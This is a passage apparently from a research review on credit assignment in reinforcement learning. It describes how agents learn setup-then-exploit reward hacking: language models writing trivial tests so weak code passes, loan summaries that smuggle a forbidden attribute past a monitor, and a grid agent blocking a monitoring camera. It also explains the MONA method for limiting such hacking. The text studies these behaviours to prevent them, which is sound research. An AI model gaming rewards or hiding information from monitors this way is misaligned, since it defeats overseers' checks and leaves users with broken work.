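Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbePO*, reduce the cost by sampling at only a few boundaries. For each group of eight responses, ProbePO allows 40 continuations, enough to test five boundaries with eight each. It chooses boundaries where the model is most uncertain about one of the next eight tokens. It then pulls each estimate towards the group's mean reward μ:

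V̂ = (8 × sampled average + 4μ)/12

ProbePO uses the changes in V̂ between boundaries to redistribute GRPO's credit within a response. The response's average credit per token stays the same.

Take the earlier group of eight coding attempts, with one success and three attempts that weakened the tests. Suppose the edit falls in the first tenth of each attempt, ProbePO tests a boundary just after it, and three of the eight continuations pass. V̂ rises from 0.125 to 0.29. The credit for the segment containing the edit becomes:

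| Attempt | GRPO | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|
| The success | 2.65 | 1.17 |
| Each of the two failures | −0.38 | 0.87 |
| Total | 1.89 | 2.91 |

The edit now gets positive credit even in attempts where the exploit didn't follow. In the successful attempt, more of the credit shifts to the later steps that turned a modest chance of passing into a pass.

ProbePO may still miss the edit. A choice that the model makes one way 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.33, while an even choice between two phrasings has an entropy of 0.69. The method could therefore test the phrasing and skip the rare preparatory action. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.27 between their uncertainty score and an estimate of how much the choice of next token affected the reward. Even so, placing the tests at random instead lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.3 points.

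With three models, ProbePO beat GRPO's average on those benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.9 points. In one comparison with matched training time, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 with ProbePO and 39.1 with GRPO after 11.14 hours on the same hardware. On DeepSeekMath-7B, ProbePO averaged 19.3 using 231 GPU-hours, and VinePPO averaged 17.3 using 944.

GRPO averaged 17.6 with the same model, slightly more than VinePPO, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that VinePPO did better. VinePPO beat GRPO on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data, but trailed on four of the other five. The two papers also used different graders, so the benefit of measuring every step may depend on the evaluation.

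### Reweighting tokens without measuring their value

Other methods change how much each token counts without estimating how it affects success. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, apply an eligibility trace to the policy but use the response's GRPO advantage in place of every TD error. Before clipping, a token j places from the end then gets the response's advantage multiplied by

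(1 − λ^(j+1))/(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.99, this weight is 1 for the last token, 64 for a token 100 places earlier, and close to 100 for any token more than about 500 places from the end. A preparatory token and a filler token beside it get almost the same weight. A simpler variant gives the first token a weight of 1 and late tokens weights close to 100. It performed about as well in the researchers' comparison, which suggests that the gains don't depend on giving early tokens more weight.

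GRPO-λ improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points across four models, with no significant difference in running time. The method also limited negative advantages to −0.1, so the trace may not account for the whole gain. Training was less stable than with GRPO.

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) measure how sensitive each token is to praise and criticism. They keep a response fixed and recompute its token probabilities after telling the model that the solution is brilliant and correct, or terrible and wrong. Among tokens whose probabilities changed noticeably in both cases, more than 91 per cent moved in the same direction, so the changes didn't indicate which tokens led to a correct answer. The most sensitive tokens were often words such as "Wait" and "Therefore".

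The method reduces the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20 per cent, then rescales all weights to keep their average at 1. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it scored on average 4.7 points higher than GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both methods made the same number of updates, but the new one had to score every response two extra times, and the smaller model's responses became longer. A token's final weight stays between 0.8 and 1.25 times its GRPO weight, so the method can't turn a penalty for preparing into a reward.

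### Critics for agents that act over many turns

For agents, a critic can assign values to whole turns instead of tokens, which leaves fewer steps between an early action and a late reward. Zhang describes Turn-PPO, which treats each response and the environment's reply as one step. If an agent weakens the tests at turn 3 and exploits them at turn 60, then with λ = 0.95 about 5 per cent of the final TD error reaches the turn-3 edit, however many tokens lie between.

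*CAPO* (2026) attributes the limited success of critics to a mismatch between token-level estimates and the agent's complete actions, and reports consistent improvements from assigning credit to whole actions. *VETTA* (2026) gives one critic two outputs, a value for each turn and one for each token, and builds it from only some of the policy's layers to save compute. Zhang also describes SWEET-RL, whose critic uses information unavailable to the agent. Such a critic could detect weakened tests from a list of changed files, even when the edit is no longer in the agent's context.

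Other evidence suggests that a trained critic may be unnecessary. Zhang reports that ITPO, which infers credit without a separate critic, did about as well as trained turn-level critics on tutoring and recommendation tasks with a fraction of the computation. This need not contradict *CAPO*, because the tasks and baselines differ. *GAGPO* (2026) combines the two approaches by bootstrapping from estimates based on groups of sampled episodes, without training a critic.

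*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends continuation sampling to agents. Its method, PROVER, has to restore the environment at a chosen turn, which for a coding agent would mean restoring its files as well as its text. PROVER refines credit only in groups with one to three successes, and a newly discovered exploit would often produce such a group. The experiments include a version of GRPO that uses the same sampling budget for additional complete episodes. Matching the sampling budget, rather than the number of updates, makes it possible to separate the benefit of more precise credit from the benefit of more samples.

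## What have experiments with setup-then-exploit strategies shown?

Ordinary reinforcement learning has taught agents to prepare for a later exploit in coding tasks, grid worlds and simulated games. The clearest evidence comes from the MONA experiments, which compare ordinary training with training that stops later rewards from reaching earlier steps. Agents prepared for the exploit when later rewards could reach the earlier steps, and usually didn't otherwise. Since these comparisons change the agent's objective, they can't show whether full returns or bootstrapping is better at carrying reward back to early actions.

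### Easy tests, then weak code

In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short Python problems described in words. In the first step of each episode, the model wrote ten tests for the problem. In the second, it wrote a program that had to pass them. If the tests were correct but too easy, a program could pass them without solving the problem.

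The two steps had separate rewards:

- **Tests.** A fixed language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. This reward counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.
- **Program.** The model earned the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The length penalty typically came to between 0.2 and 1, so it could matter as much as passing the tests.

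Easy tests lose nothing under these rules, because the judge gives full marks to any correct test. The threshold for preparing is therefore zero.

The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. Ordinary training produced high measured returns, but the programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA, which credited the test-writing step only with the judge's score, produced lower measured returns and better programs. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests and weak code during training, so the difference isn't simply due to MONA agents never finding that strategy.

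Transcripts show how the strategy developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

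By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it chose an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016. Later in training, its programs returned a constant.

Narrow tests may have spread first because they also help an honest programmer. A program with a mistake in an unusual case will pass if no test covers that case. Writing narrow tests can therefore earn credit before the agent learns to write deliberately weak code.

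The experiment was limited by its prompt and its short episodes. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well to show improvement, and they believe this subtly affected exploration. Each episode had only two steps, although each response could run to 4,096 tokens. Training used a policy gradient and a learned value estimator, but other details are proprietary, so the published description doesn't include enough to tell how much credit reached the tests through observed returns and how much through the estimator.

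### A later decision shapes an earlier summary

A second experiment used the same model and training scheme, with five runs per method. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned a personal attribute the agent was supposed to ignore. In the artificial data, this attribute predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

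Each decision earned 1 or −1, so an agent that ignored the attribute could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Agents given ordinary training scored higher while almost never triggering the monitor. The reward for the decision had trained them to include the forbidden information in their summaries. MONA agents scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the attribute in each application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not.

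The monitor seems to have had little effect on these results. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, and the outcome was qualitatively the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention the attribute before training.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the two steps had adapted to each other by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries were influencing a model that had not learned anything about them. Later in training, the agent did considerably better than the copy because its decisions had adapted to its summaries.

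Preparation and exploit reinforce each other in much the same way in the ten-step example. But the measure alone doesn't identify reward hacking. The MONA agents also did much better than the untrained copy, because they had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries.

### How MONA removes the later reward

In the agent's objective, MONA replaces the expected value of the next state with an overseer's approval:

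- ordinary objective: r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]
- MONA: rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, MONA co-author David Lindner explained that rᴵ is often zero for intermediate steps because the outcome has not occurred yet. The approval then provides most of the guidance. In the coding and loan experiments, the judge's score and the monitor's penalty served as the approval.

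The change takes little code with a policy gradient. The researchers collected complete episodes, split them into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward and ran the usual update. Each step then counts as its own episode, so its credit can't include later rewards or a critic's estimate of them.

MONA does not stop the agent from exploiting a state that is already prepared. In the ten-step example, the exploit at p9 still has an immediate reward of 10, compared with 1 for the honest task. If some episodes begin with weakened tests, MONA will teach the agent to exploit them unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the reward. In the coding experiment, the agent could have passed its tests in a single step by writing the expected answers into the program. Lindner said that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, since the agent can still seek high approval within a step.

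The effect on preparing depends on how the approval is defined. Suppose the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert who always does the honest task. Then p1 and u1 are both worth 1, so preparing gets −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 and skipping gets 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert when it is trained with this kind of approval.

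The MONA paper also proves that MONA finds the best policy, as judged by the measured reward, if the approval equals the next state's value under that policy. In the ten-step example, such approval gives the preparing action a score of −0.1 + 10 = 9.9, and the agent learns the full exploit from single-step updates. Cutting the episode into steps therefore prevents the exploit only if the approval also leaves out the exploit's value.

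### Blocking the camera

The third MONA experiment tested how far ahead an agent must look before the exploit becomes attractive. The agent is on a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box. But the agent can also block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

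An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the total penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box. Blocking the camera therefore gives the agent a higher return whenever it has time to finish.

The main experiment used *value iteration*, which calculates values from a complete description of the environment. Starting from zero, it repeatedly sets each state's value to the highest available total of immediate reward and the next state's value. Each round carries reward back one step, so after M rounds the agent takes account of M steps of reward. In the ten-step example, the value of preparing would be −0.1 for any M up to 9 and 9.9 at M = 10.

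For the approval, the researchers used the values of a policy that pushes in exactly one box, sometimes with random noise added. They then varied M from 1, which is MONA, to the full episode:

- With accurate approval and M = 1, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As M increased, it blocked the camera from more of the possible starting positions.
- With noisier approval, the agent needed a larger M to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some values of M gave strong performance without the exploit.
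- With no approval at all, the agent needed a larger M to put any box in the hole, but it exploited less than with very noisy approval.

In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning the exploit. A larger grid made both the exploit and the intended solution take longer, but the pattern stayed much the same. The safe range of M therefore depends on how many steps the exploit takes, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

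Value iteration evaluates every action in every state and has no sampling noise, so the sweep shows when blocking the camera becomes the best choice, but not how long an agent would take to discover it.

An appendix partly fills this gap with PPO, which has to learn from its own episodes. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera, while PPO with MONA converged on pushing in a single box. In another test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the exploit in about as many training steps as MONA had needed to learn the task from scratch. The paper plots the best of three runs but reports that all three behaved similarly. Since the starting policy already used the exploit, the change must have come from how MONA assigns credit rather than from a failure to find the exploit.

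### Looking a few steps ahead

Farquhar and colleagues also propose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, called *M-step myopia*. It credits an action with the rewards in a fixed window, followed by the overseer's approval of the next action:

rᴵᵢ + γrᴵᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᴵᵢ₊ₘ + rᴬᵢ₊ₘ₊₁

This has the form of an n-step return with approval in place of the critic's estimate. Unlike a discount, it can give nearby rewards full weight while excluding distant ones entirely. The camera experiment used a slightly different version. As described, it adds the approval to the reward at every step, so a longer window also counts more approvals.

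Rewards beyond an action's window can still affect it indirectly, because the agent's later actions have windows that extend further. For example, a reward at step 9 can influence the action at step 5, which can change what the agent earns at step 6, and step 6 may fall inside the window of an action at step 2. The researchers describe these indirect effects as hard to predict, but probably milder than those of ordinary training.

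A longer window does not always raise the total reward. The paper constructs a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short window can also find a longer exploit by chance if the preparation itself earns high reward within the window.

### When approval comes from outcomes

Basing an overseer's approval of an action on what follows can bring the exploit back, even when the agent trains on one step at a time. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden attribute.

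The approval in this test is a sampled estimate of value, computed by completing the episode and measuring the return. This is much like continuation sampling, except that a frozen policy takes the later actions. In the ten-step example, if the frozen policy is the starting policy, preparing gets 1.8 and skipping gets 0.9, the same values that ordinary training would use at the start. At p9 the agent separately learns to exploit because the immediate reward is higher. It ends up both preparing and exploiting, for a return of 9.9.

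Freezing the policy removes the feedback between preparing and exploiting. The approval for preparing reflects only the frozen policy, however often the agent itself learns to exploit. If the frozen policy exploits in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes, the approval will continue to discourage preparing. In ordinary training, the same agent might eventually cross that threshold as it exploits more often.

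Other ways of predicting outcomes raise the same problem. The paper considers an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders who notice the hidden information in a loan summary would forecast a high reward without mentioning that the strategy is unwanted. An accurate critic would do the same. Replacing the approval with a critic's estimate of the next state's value turns MONA back into one-step actor-critic training.

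The researchers therefore rank approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive method, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice, the overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the real outcome and repeats the usual credit calculation, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

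### Costs and objections

MONA lowers measured reward almost by definition, and Farquhar and colleagues think a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with it. The designer must also choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. The researchers intend MONA for systems whose exploits people can no longer reliably detect or correct. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

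They also cite Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. One objection is that it makes the overseer's job much harder. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm determines which actions led to it. With myopic training, the overseer has to predict the consequences of every action. To train a Go program, for instance, someone would have to judge each move before the game was over.

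Defenders reply that plans lasting years require predictions anyway, and that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Another suggestion is to let the overseer watch the whole episode before scoring each action. The frozen-model experiment gives a reason for caution, because scores based on outcomes can reward the same preparation that ordinary training rewards.

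A more theoretical objection is that myopic training is equivalent to ordinary training with a different reward. Let M(s,a) be the overseer's score for an action. An ordinary agent with the reward

R = M(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′)

has M as its optimal action values, so it prefers the same actions. Suppose the overseer in the ten-step example gives preparing and exploiting a score of 0 and every other action a score of 1. With γ = 1, the equivalent rewards are −1 for preparing, 1 for the honest task and 0 for everything else. Ordinary training with these rewards also teaches the agent to skip preparation and do the honest task.

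The equivalence holds when the overseer's scores are known, but the argument for myopia is about mistakes in those scores. In ordinary training, one mistaken reward at step 9 can change the credit given to every earlier action. Under MONA, the mistake affects only the action at step 9, unless the overseer makes a related mistake about the earlier ones. People may also find it easier to reject a strange action than to write a reward that never favours it. Critics answer that approval good enough to train a very capable agent would have to track consequences closely, and would then contain many of the same mistakes.

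How an agent is trained also differs from how it plans. Both sides of the argument accept that an agent may learn to reason about the long term if it earns approval for useful long-term steps. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking. A model could still pursue such a strategy for other reasons, such as a general disposition it acquired elsewhere.

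The experiments do not settle the main disagreement, which is over how much performance is lost. In the camera task, the approval came from a policy that already solved the problem. The coding and loan tasks were simple enough that a fixed model could give useful scores. None of the three tasks required an honest strategy that the overseer could not foresee.

### Preparation without reward in hide-and-seek

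Much longer sequences appeared in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams with PPO, generalized advantage estimation and a separate critic. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. After that, the hiders earned 1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite.

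Touching objects earned no reward, but the hiders could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After about 25 million episodes, they learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb over the walls with ramps. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

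The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along while holding a box, even when standing on it. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building their shelter.

Building a shelter is a legitimate strategy and riding a box exploits a weakness in the simulation, but both pose the same credit problem because an agent has to move an object long before it gains from doing so. A hider that locks a ramp at step 50 waits 46 steps for any reward. With λ = 0.95 in the eligibility trace, only about 9 per cent of a TD error would travel that far back, even without discounting, so most of the credit would have to come through the critic's estimates.

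During training, the critic saw the full state of the game, including objects hidden from the agent, so it could tell whether someone had already locked a ramp. Baker and colleagues didn't train a version without a critic, so their results can't show that the critic was necessary. Competition helped because each new strategy gave the other team a reason to learn something else.

With the default settings, agents took 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Halving the batch size hardly changed this number, but runs with a quarter of the default batch size or less never converged. Noisier gradient estimates could explain the failure, although the researchers didn't measure the noise.

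Ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable long-term strategy. Farquhar and colleagues report an inconclusive experiment in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. Both would have earned more by taking turns, with one giving up an auction now to win a later one cheaply. The agents sometimes tried this and earned higher rewards, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits, which is also how MONA agents bid. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had much longer episodes than the other language-model tasks and updates from more than one agent.

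### Agents trained only for immediate reward

Setting the discount to zero should remove any reason to prepare, but it doesn't always do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step depends on what it did last time:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
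|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it works like a preparatory action. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. But an agent that maximizes only the current reward should defect every time.

REINFORCE with γ = 0 learned to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still updated its policy on immediate reward alone, but learners that had cooperated in the past tended to have higher rewards at selection time.

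The same thing could happen with MONA if a developer trains many agents with it and keeps those with the highest measured return. In the ten-step example, an agent that happens to prepare and exploit earns 9.9, while the others earn about 1. Selection would favour that agent even though no update rewarded its preparation.

Another experiment used population-based training in a simulated news service, where a program predicted which articles users would click. The training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and drove the mix of users towards a single type more quickly. The accuracy improved partly because the users became easier to predict. The simulation was designed so that recommendations would influence users, so the experiment shows how selection can strengthen this influence but doesn't measure how large it is on real services.

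As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative action. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work in the news simulation.

Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection between learners. In those runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time because it kept only one value for each action and didn't observe its previous action. When defecting had the higher value, the agent repeated it, so most of its defections followed earlier ones and earned −0.5. This lowered the value of defecting until it matched the value of cooperating. An agent that kept separate values for each previous action would learn that defecting earns 0.5 more whichever action came before.

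REINFORCE avoids this trap because it samples each action from the current policy. Apart from slow changes in that policy, each action is independent of the previous one, so the previous action's effect averages out.

The Q-learning failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting and an initial state of cooperation. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect. None of these experiments cleanly compares estimators. In the Q-learning experiment, the two learners also explored differently. MONA changes which rewards count towards an action, and the hide-and-seek agents all used the same type of algorithm. A direct comparison would keep the task, rewards and exploration fixed, and change only how the exploit's reward reaches the preparatory action.
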